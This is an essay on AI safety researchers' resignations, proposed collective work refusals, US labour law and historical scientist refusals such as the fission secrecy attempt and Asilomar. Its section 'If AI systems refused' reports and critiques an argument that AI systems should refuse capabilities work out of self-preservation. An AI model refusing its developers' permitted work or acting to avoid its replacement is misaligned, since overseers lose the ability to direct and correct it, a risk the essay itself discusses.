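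Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February. He wrote that the world was "in peril", partly because of AI and biological weapons, and that his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026). He gave no concrete examples, El Observador notes, so outsiders couldn't judge whether Anthropic had done anything wrong. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* observes that resignation letters sometimes advertise the writer's next company, but that seems unlikely here because Sharma said he hoped to study poetry.

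Some people left over narrower issues. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would lead the company to manipulate users, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over its agreement with the Pentagon. She objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to weapons that could kill without human authorisation.

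Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September received far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he thought Anthropic's safety work was earnest but no longer believed any company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", which is essentially Hinton's excuse.

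Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares would have vested two months later, according to Axios' *Scoop*. He still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected competition to make companies cut corners. His evidence was therefore mostly about what people inside the companies believed.

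Two senior colleagues quickly confirmed that part. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of the risk appears earlier, also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said more senior employees tended to be more worried. If Coxon had not resigned, they might have said this later or not at all.

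Vie McCoy, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned around the beginning of December. McCoy feared that humans would survive but be permanently powerless under the rule of machines, and no longer believed the job was helping to prevent this, according to *ओपनएआई के शोधकर्ता ने दिया इस्तीफा*, a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. McCoy called this prospect "p(zoo)", after "p(doom)", the industry's slang for the probability of catastrophe. McCoy considers voluntary slowdowns by companies inadequate and now works full-time on Coevolution, a project meant to help humans develop alongside AI. Its first conference was on 4–6 December, so it is too early to look for effects.

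### What changed at the companies

Coxon's post had over 115 million views within about a day, and a Senate candidate in Michigan commented on it. But nobody has shown that any of these resignations delayed a model. Coxon acknowledged that his leaving alone would not slow the race, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

The order of events makes it hard to give the resignations much credit. Later in the month that Sharma left, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in August, before Coxon resigned. By then OpenAI had also begun training a significantly more powerful model, Nolan reports. Neither company answered requests for comment about Coxon from the American public radio network NPR (Pfeiffer and Jingnan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*).

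Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Coxon may have influenced its timing or tone, but Amodei gave other reasons, and the employees' statement had already used the phrase in July. OpenAI's broader pause in late September followed more trouble with its agents. Anthropic's delay in November had no such trigger, so staff worries may have counted for more there, though the worries of those who stayed probably mattered as much as those of anyone who had left.

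If one researcher contributes about nine hours of a year's progress, outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect the delay caused by a refusal, because the company keeps its training schedule secret and changes it for many other reasons. So we should expect no measured slowdown whether refusals have a small direct effect or none.

The clearest change to follow a resignation was to OpenAI's rules on what departing employees could say. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company when he left. After press reports about these agreements, OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would stop using them, which made it less risky for others to give warnings later. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, and he could hardly have published Plan A as an OpenAI employee.

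### Quitting or staying

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander started a long argument about quitting with a post called *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies, employees and countries worried about AI should stop working on it even if their rivals carry on. His definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, includes the claim that worried employees should quit even if they work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and even if their company is better than its competitors.

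Alexander would most like a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. Failing that, he thinks humanity's best chance is for the most careful companies to reach powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Those companies would need staff who take the danger seriously, so he worries that SURA would ruin this fallback to improve the odds of a pause. He guessed that a really good version of the fallback would work at least 90 percent of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve the problem with a lead of 6–12 months. The actual lead may be even shorter, because the leading American companies are so closely matched.

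Resignations by worried researchers change who remains at a company. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are very worried about catastrophe. If half of them quit and the company replaces them from a pool in which only 5 percent are worried, the worried share falls from 20 percent to 10.5 percent. If the replacements are nearly as skilled, the company will work almost as fast, but it will have lost almost half of the people most likely to object to a reckless decision.

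Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, the company lost most of its most safety-conscious employees in the year after its board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, while its total staff grew by nearly 1,000, to 1,700. OpenAI's models later caused serious incidents, but so did Anthropic's, even though Anthropic had kept many more of its worried staff. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause despite their presence, so worried employees who stay may have some influence, but they plainly don't control what the company does.

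Mowshowitz agrees that if everyone who worried about AI left the industry, the fallback would suffer. He doubts that a few departures do the same damage, and he thinks quitting and raising the alarm obviously works. He also rejects outright the argument that it's fine to do something evil because someone else would do it anyway. In his view, anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

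In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the fallback itself. He compares it with openly nationalistic calls for America to win the AI race. He finds Alexander's version much wiser in tone but practically the same, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up to stay ahead of the bad side. A rival who hears this has little reason to slow down. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander replied that he puts an agreed pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second.

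Safety researchers who stay at a company also add to its reputation, which can help it recruit people who make models more capable. Coxon, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic because Anthropic was known for its safety work, and then worked on pretraining there. A safety researcher who considers only her own experiments when deciding whether to stay overlooks this effect.

Researchers have options between resigning and carrying on as before. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander attacked an unnecessarily crude kind of stopping. A company could halt its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. A researcher can do something similar by staying and declining tasks he thinks are harmful. If the company fires him, colleagues and journalists will ask why. One reply to a forum post titled *do you work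 at an ai lab please quit* made a similar point, expecting that a company couldn't fire an expensive researcher for refusing to work because it would look too bad. But the company could quietly give him a harmless job with no influence, and hardly anyone outside would hear about his refusal.

Whether a researcher should quit probably depends on the job. Anthropic lost some capabilities work when Coxon left but some safety work when Sharma left, so Sharma's departure needed a larger effect on public opinion, or on his colleagues, to do any good. Hubinger stayed and continued his research while saying publicly that Anthropic had no adequate plan. Other employees can do the same only if their managers tolerate it, and they will find it harder to say that the work should stop while still being paid to do it.

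## Collective refusal: how many researchers, in which companies, for how long

Coxon admitted that his leaving Anthropic would not by itself slow the race. The company could replace him or ask his colleagues to cover for him. It would have far more trouble if half its researchers stopped work on the same day, especially if researchers at rival companies stopped too, because there would be few people left to hire. Refusing together is also safer for each researcher, since a company might hesitate to fire five hundred employees at once.

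Many researchers may be willing to refuse as part of a group but not alone. Each has to guess what the others will do, and they could all keep working for years while waiting for someone else to stop.

### How one person can change the outcome

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices of this kind, such as whether to join a riot. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person.

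Suppose a company has 100 researchers, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 stops work whatever anyone else does. The one with threshold 1 sees this and stops too. That makes two, which is enough for the researcher with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still stops, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. The average threshold has risen by only 0.01, but the number of people refusing has fallen from 100 to one.

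The two companies' staffs are almost identical, but an outsider might conclude that the first was full of rebels and the second had a single eccentric. The absence of a walkout is therefore weak evidence about how many researchers would join one. An employer could also prevent a walkout by acting on just one person. If managers fire the employee with threshold 1, or give him an interesting new job, the other 98 never walk out. Firing him could backfire, though, if it angers his colleagues enough to lower their thresholds.

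In the model, everyone can see how many people have acted, but staff at AI companies mostly discuss their worries in private. This is partly why Coxon's resignation mattered. One Anthropic employee wrote that he "took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Within days, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. This looks like a small cascade, but of warnings rather than refusals to work. People give up much less by speaking than by stopping work, so their thresholds for speaking are presumably lower.

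### The conditional pledge

In May 2026, the post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed a conditional pledge for AI researchers, inspired partly by the biologists who agreed to stop work on mirror life. Each signer would promise to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company signed the same promise, so nobody would have to go first. The post doesn't specify K or N. Signers could take unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

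The organisers would first survey staff, asking whether they would sign any version of the pledge and what would put them off. If enough were interested, the organisers would build a secure website. Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the site would keep the names secret unless enough people signed to trigger the pledge. Until then it would publish only the number of signers at each company, without naming the company, such as 27 at one and 98 at another. People could withdraw if their circumstances changed.

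A pledge could get the second group of 100 researchers to stop. Suppose it takes effect when 50 people have signed. The 50 researchers with the lowest thresholds can sign safely, because none of them needs more than 49 others to stop. They stop together, the researcher with threshold 50 joins them, and the rest follow one by one. But a pledge can't make people willing to stop. If 40 researchers would stop only after 60 others had, and the remaining 60 would never stop, the pledge would fail no matter how many signatures it required.

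The post counts seven frontier companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring N signatures at each gives the least willing staff a veto. If N were 100, a thousand signatures at Anthropic would have no effect while DeepSeek had 99. A fixed number is also a much larger share of a small company than of a large one, so a percentage might be better.

Signers would take serious risks. Their employers might fire them, and some couldn't afford to lose several months' pay. Foreigners on H-1B visas, which many American technology companies use to hire skilled workers, have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job, so a six-month stoppage could force them to leave the country. Immigrants with citizenship or permanent residence would not face this problem. Researchers in China would have fewer examples of collective action to follow, might attract government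 attention, and could lose more than their jobs.

The website also has to check that signers really work at these companies without alerting the companies, and according to the post, no method of checking a work email address is free of risk. A leak would give employers a list of the people most likely to strike. But if the names stay secret, nobody reading the count could tell whether the signers were leading researchers or new recruits, or how many would keep their word.

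The post argues that the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A high count would impress governments more than another open letter, because the signers would be offering to give something up. A low count would show that researchers are reluctant to act, which would strengthen the case for regulation. The first claim is plausible, but the second is weak, because a low count might only mean that the organisers had chosen a bad value of N or that people didn't trust the website.

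### How much a walkout would delay

Nobody seems to have measured well how AI progress depends on the number of researchers, so an estimate has to start from an assumption. A company with four times as many researchers probably doesn't advance four times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people advance twice as fast.

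If half the researchers stop, research continues at √0.5, or 71 percent, of its old speed. Over six months the company loses 29 percent of its progress, or about 1.8 months. If 90 percent stop, the speed falls to √0.1, or 32 percent, and the company loses about 4.1 months. The table compares these results with those under other assumptions. All the results count only researchers whom the company fails to replace.

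| What progress depends on | Months lost if half stop for six months | Months lost if 90 percent stop for six months |
|---|---|---|
| **Directly proportional to research labour** | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| **Square root of research labour** | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| **Mostly compute (fifth root of research labour)** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Square root, with AI doing nine-tenths of the labour** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The last row assumes that AI can replace the missing humans, so losing half the people removes only a twentieth of the total labour. If humans still have to do some essential steps, the loss could be far greater. A reader of the pledge proposal suggested that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers, which corresponds to the third row. The proposal's author replied that the companies still need their researchers, but that the researchers' time to have a major impact may be running out.

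These numbers probably overstate the lasting delay. During a long stoppage the company would hire, and its remaining staff would learn new skills. The strikers might also return with ideas from their six months away and make up some of the lost time.

The number of people needed depends on who they are. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post by Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, who guessed that the 1,386 signers of the petition "Pacing the Frontier" were about 8 to 10 percent of frontier company staff. If a tenth of the researchers stopped for six months, the square-root rule gives a delay of only about nine days. But if only 3,000 people have the skills to improve frontier models, and all the signers are among them, 46 percent of those people would be stopping and the delay would be about seven weeks. The delay would probably be closer to nine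 days, because the signers include executives and people at companies well behind the frontier.

### Which companies, and for how long

The estimate so far covers only the companies whose staff stop, but the world's best AI will keep improving if others carry on. Suppose the followers are four months behind the leaders and don't depend on them at all. If every researcher at the leading companies stops for a year, the followers reach the leaders' old position after four months and keep going. The stoppage then delays the world's best AI by only four months, even though the leaders lose twelve.

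Under these assumptions, a walkout that sets the leaders back by less than four months delays the frontier by the same amount, and setting them back further adds no delay. If half the researchers stopped work for six months, that would delay the frontier by 1.8 months. Delaying it by more than four months would require the followers' staff to join.

The delay is longer if followers rely on copying the leaders. Suppose they catch up at their usual pace but then advance at half speed because they have nobody to imitate. They spend four months catching up and make four months' worth of progress in the remaining eight, so the frontier ends the year eight months behind where it would have been. If they can't pass the leaders at all, the delay is twelve months.

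The reader who raised the question of resources estimated that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind, based on their scores on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. He concluded that a year-long pause would need people at xAI to take part. A walkout at only one leading company would achieve even less, because its closest rivals may be weeks behind. But if researchers in both the United States and China stopped, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. The Chinese companies are therefore worth including in a pledge, even though their staff would find it hardest to sign.

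If half of OpenAI's researchers stopped work for six months and no one else did, AI development worldwide would hardly slow, but OpenAI would fall nearly two months behind in an industry where Amodei considers six weeks very substantial. Its managers might make large concessions to avoid that. So researchers at a single company probably have more power to win specific demands, such as outside auditors or more safety staff, than to slow AI down.

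### The unilateralist's curse

If any one of several people can do something that would affect everyone, and each decides based on their own estimate of the consequences, it will happen more often than it should, even if they all mean well. Some estimates will be too optimistic by chance, and it takes only one person to act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

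If each of the seven companies has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a disastrous AI system is safe to build, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52 percent. With 20 companies it is 88 percent. Real companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their mistakes are probably related, which lowers these numbers. If the companies were always wrong together, the chance would be 10 percent.

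A partial walkout doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse, because it leaves the decision to the optimists who stay at work, perhaps at a company where hardly anyone was worried. One remedy is for optimists to treat other people's doubts as evidence. A researcher who thinks a project is safe has good reason to reconsider if hundreds of equally well-informed colleagues give up their pay rather than work on it.

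Walking out unilaterally can also be a mistake. If a few researchers at a careful company stop work, they might help a reckless rival take the lead, as Alexander fears. A conditional pledge gives some protection because it takes effect only if many people at every company have independently judged that stopping is a good idea.

### Organising under American labour law

Alexander thinks worried employees who stay in their jobs should organise. In November 2026 he argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that they don't need an officially recognised union. American law protects "concerted activity", which can be as little as two employees acting together over their working conditions. They could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

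He expects them to succeed mainly because they are scarce. A coffee chain can replace its baristas, so their unions depend on the law. He thinks that if a dozen top AI researchers threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Courts have since narrowed the right to strike, according to *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, an article in the Columbia Law Review. Whether an employer may fire a striker depends on the strike's purpose, its timing and how the strikers behave, according to *Right to strike and picket*, a guide from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act. The table applies these rules to AI researchers.

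| Type of refusal | May the company fire them? | Do they get their jobs back? |
|---|---|---|
| **Strike over pay, staffing or other working conditions** | No | Yes, unless the company has hired permanent replacements; then they wait for an opening |
| **Strike against an unfair labour practice, such as firing people for organising** | No | Yes, immediately |
| **Strike over a purely political demand, such as a world treaty** | Probably | Only if the company agrees |
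| **Staying at their desks but refusing to work, or striking on and off** | Yes | Only if the company agrees |

Employers have been able to replace strikers permanently since the Supreme Court decided *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* in 1938, as Truthout recounts. According to the NLRB, people who strike over working conditions remain employees even if they are replaced, and the company has to give them preference when it next has openings. Alexander therefore slightly overstates the risk when he says companies can replace strikers and then fire them because their jobs are filled. He is probably right that a frontier company couldn't find hundreds of replacements quickly.

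A pledge to come to work but do only safety research looks legally weak. According to the NLRB, the Supreme Court has ruled that the law doesn't protect sit-down strikes, in which employees stay in the workplace and refuse to work. Refusing half of one's job while collecting full pay is similar. A full walkout would be safer, if the researchers could connect it to their working conditions. The National Labor Relations Act also doesn't cover supervisors, who could include senior researchers who direct a team.

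Many safety demands affect working conditions, including protection for whistleblowers and the size of safety teams. Alexander suggests starting with demands about AI that does AI research, because such AI threatens researchers' own jobs and would interest colleagues who don't worry about extinction. He doesn't expect courts to treat extinction as a workplace issue, because it would damage everything else as much as working conditions. Employees could still strike over the risk of extinction, but the company could then legally fire them.

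### Agreements between staff at different companies

Alexander's most ambitious idea is for employees to make agreements that would be legally riskier for their employers. A joint slowdown by companies might break antitrust law, but he says negotiations between unions get less scrutiny. His example is an agreement about looped transformers, models that pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing each word. These models do more of their reasoning in numbers that nobody can easily read, and less in text that a supervisor can check.

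Suppose OpenAI's managers say they have to build a model because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's employees could ask organised staff at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company tried. If both groups promised to refuse, neither company would need to fear that the other would build it first. Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model, but governments might base a rule that binds everyone on the employees' agreement.

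Alexander admits that this example is near the edge of what is legal, particularly if executives appeared to be using their employees to make a deal for them. He would still welcome a borderline case, because he thinks the publicity would help and a court might take longer to decide than companies will take to build general AI. The legal risk might still worry researchers with families to support.

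Employees could also check whether their company keeps its promises. At Anthropic, for instance, organised staff could confirm that the company really delayed its training run, which would help managers who are telling the truth. But employees who own shares in their company have a reason to protect its reputation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Alexander writes that the accusations against them now seem false, and that OpenAI was probably angry about a leak and punished people near it. The news reports are less conclusive.

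OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it fired of telling an outside safety researcher about its model designs. Its security staff asked them to unlock their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article. OpenAI said it had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. It didn't specify the breach in the statement, which is printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

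Each researcher describes being given a different reason for the firing. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says managers implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang says managers accused her of opening an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says she had asked the company to remove the access and reported the mistake within minutes, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*.

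If OpenAI fired them for acting together with colleagues over their working conditions, it may have committed an unfair labour practice, and employees who went on strike in protest would have the strongest protection in the table. If they broke a reasonable confidentiality rule, they probably have no such claim. Their former colleagues don't know which is true, so they can't tell where the limits are, and some may decide to say less.

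The episode is also some evidence against Alexander's view that scarcity protects researchers, since OpenAI fired three well-known people at once even though it presumably expected bad publicity. But three safety researchers have much less bargaining power than dozens of the people who train OpenAI's models.

### Petitions, unions and strikes so far

A petition asks someone else to act, while a refusal withholds work. AI company employees have produced many petitions and very few refusals.

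"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement that Leo Gao supported, is the best-known petition. It calls for international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research (quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*), but doesn't ask signers to stop anything. Amodei and Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, both signed it. A chief executive can sign such a letter and still start a training run the next day. The signatures show that many insiders want governments to be able to slow AI research, but not how many insiders would give up a month's pay to help bring that about.

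Earlier petitions about military work had little success. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 at OpenAI opposed the use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, and more than 600 at Google asked its chief executive to refuse classified work. The companies made their deals with the Pentagon anyway (Lovely, *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*). At Meta, more than 1,600 staff signed a petition against the company's plan to train AI on records of their computer use (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*).

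The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff may lead to something stronger. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon resigned and encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. The group wants to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments, and Alexander says it is already supporting people who want to organise.

Google DeepMind's staff in London have gone furthest. In May, 98 percent of the Communication Workers Union members who voted there supported seeking union recognition. They mainly object to the Israeli and American militaries using Google's AI. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, and that they have considered "research strikes", in which they would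 stop work likely to improve Google's Gemini models significantly.

Talks with the company failed, and on 12 November two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to allow a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026, citing WIRED). It could cover about 1,200 people (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). Managers argue that a union could negotiate only over things like hours and holiday pay, not over which technologies people work on. If they are right, the unions could win the ballot without gaining the right to refuse work on particular technologies. Staff also know that protest is risky. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel (The National, *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026), and Lovely puts that year's total at 50.

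By early December there had been no reported walkout by researchers at a frontier company over the danger of advanced AI. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, told Steinhorn that AI companies can't afford strikes but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike." Hundreds of people marched to the San Francisco offices of AI companies in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026), but a march doesn't withhold research. In September, about 14,000 security guards, some of whom protect the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, voted to authorise a strike. They work for contractors, and their dispute was over labour practices, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026).

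Tech workers have little experience of collective action. Only 3.7 percent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10 percent in other work. Alexander thinks AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027, which would leave them little time to learn to act collectively.

### If AI systems refused

If AI takes over most of the research, the systems doing the work would have the leverage that researchers have now. Manheim addresses those systems in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, arguing that any AI that can choose its own research should decline any work that isn't mainly about safety.

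He appeals partly to their self-interest. A model that helps to build a better model is creating its replacement rather than improving itself, and the company will probably discard the old one when the new one is ready. The company will also try to give the new model goals that suit the company, which may not be the old model's. Even a model that cared nothing for humans might do badly in a world of uncontrolled competition between AI systems, where nobody can slow down.

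By the square-root rule, if AI did nine-tenths of the research and all of it refused to work for six months, the company would lose 4.1 months of progress, as much as if 90 percent of its researchers walked out today for the same period. A refusal might also be easier to coordinate among AIs than among human researchers, because copies of the same model are likely to respond to an argument in the same way. Either all of them could refuse or none.

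But a company can retrain a model that refuses, which it can't do to a chemist or a programmer. Manheim concedes that developers could keep trying until a model complied, or punish refusals during training. He also accepts that current systems may have too little independence for the argument to apply, that some might not care about surviving, and that others might see their successors as a good way to achieve their own goals. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because a developer needs only one capable model that agrees to do the work.

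A more serious objection is that safety researchers generally want AI systems to accept correction from humans. A model that refuses its developer's instructions because it disagrees with the company's plans might later refuse to be shut down for the same reason. Appealing to its wish to survive could strengthen the motive that people fear. A model that openly declines a task leaves humans free to decide what to do next, unlike one that pretends to help while secretly spoiling the work. Manheim is asking for open refusal, but a developer that saw its research slow down might have trouble telling whether the cause was refusal or sabotage.

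## Earlier refusals by scientists, and technologies that were held back

AI researchers have signed petitions about the danger of their work, but very few have stopped doing it. Physicists and biologists have sometimes gone further by keeping discoveries secret, leaving projects, turning down grants or agreeing not to do certain experiments. Governments and the public have also held back technologies that some people wanted, including human reproductive cloning and new nuclear reactors. In most of these cases it is clear who carried on with the work, but who would carry on with AI development is still a guess.

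### Keeping nuclear fission secret

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released more neutrons, these could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might release enough energy to power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, had worried about such a reaction for five years. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, France's leading nuclear physicist, that scientists might have to stop publishing on the subject.

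Szilard nearly succeeded, as the historian Spencer Weart shows in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Enrico Fermi, whose group at Columbia University was doing similar experiments, disliked secrecy but gave way to his colleagues and asked a journal to hold back their papers. A laboratory in Washington, leading British physicists and Niels Bohr all agreed to cooperate. Under the plan, authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

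Joliot-Curie refused, cabling in April, "My opinion is to publish now." The official American history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes his refusal to a single American letter published in a journal before everyone had joined the plan. Weart found more reasons. A news release had wrongly credited the Washington laboratory with a French discovery, so the French thought the Americans were already leaking results. They also believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away, and feared they would have trouble raising money for research on nuclear power if someone else published first. The proposal had come from two refugees rather than from Fermi or Bohr, which made it harder to believe that everyone would keep to it.

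The French group published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, and the Columbia group published too. The French paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. One unwilling group was enough to end the plan. The conditional pledge proposed in 2026 has the same weakness, because it needs signers at every frontier company.

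A second attempt, in June 1940, worked much better. As German troops were defeating France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee showed sensitive papers to only a few researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so their authors would lose little credit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists extra for papers they couldn't publish.

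This secrecy may have affected the war. Fermi had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that carbon would work well in a reactor, but he reluctantly kept the result to himself. German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Some important research was still published. A physicist at Princeton withheld a paper after unknowingly describing the easiest route to a bomb in it, but two researchers at Berkeley published the first step of the same process because they hadn't realized how it could be used.

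The physicists of 1940 stopped publishing but continued their research, which contributed to the American bomb. AI companies that keep their training methods secret similarly withhold knowledge from rivals without slowing their own work.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project, and he asked to leave. In *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat, Holdren calls him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds after that. The project, which employed more than 100,000 people, tested a bomb seven months later.

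Rotblat describes his departure from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). The head of security there produced a thick file accusing him of being a Soviet spy. Rotblat easily refuted most of it, but he still had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. A box containing all his research notes disappeared from a train during his journey home.

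Because of that promise, his departure couldn't persuade anyone else to leave. Coxon and the other researchers who resigned from AI companies in 2026 could at least explain their decisions to the public. Rotblat's influence came later. He moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

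Rotblat also asked why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany didn't leave. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and planned to debate the bomb's use only after the test. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. But he wrote that these people were a minority, and that most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work.

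### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan on a summer course in 1971, her instructor worried that the altered bacteria might make people ill. She never did the experiment, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In 1973 another of Berg's students cloned animal genes in bacteria with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer. Cohen and Boyer later got the patents.

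In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to stop experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Many scientists protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says the moratorium was "universally observed". It lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided to resume the research under strict safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad then issued.

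The biologists gave up little, since the pause was short and covered only some experiments, and they expected to go back to work afterwards. Berg says they gained the public's trust and avoided restrictive national laws. The danger turned out to be much smaller than they had feared, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health after hundreds of millions of experiments. The pause was still reasonable, because nobody could have been sure of this in 1974 and waiting to find out more took only seven months.

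The rules worked less well once there was money to be made. Stanford applied for its patent in November 1974, during the moratorium, and argued that holding a patent would help it control the technology safely. Boyer cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi notes that in the race that followed to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new guidelines. Berg himself doubts that another Asilomar would work in disputes where people have strong financial interests or deep ethical disagreements.

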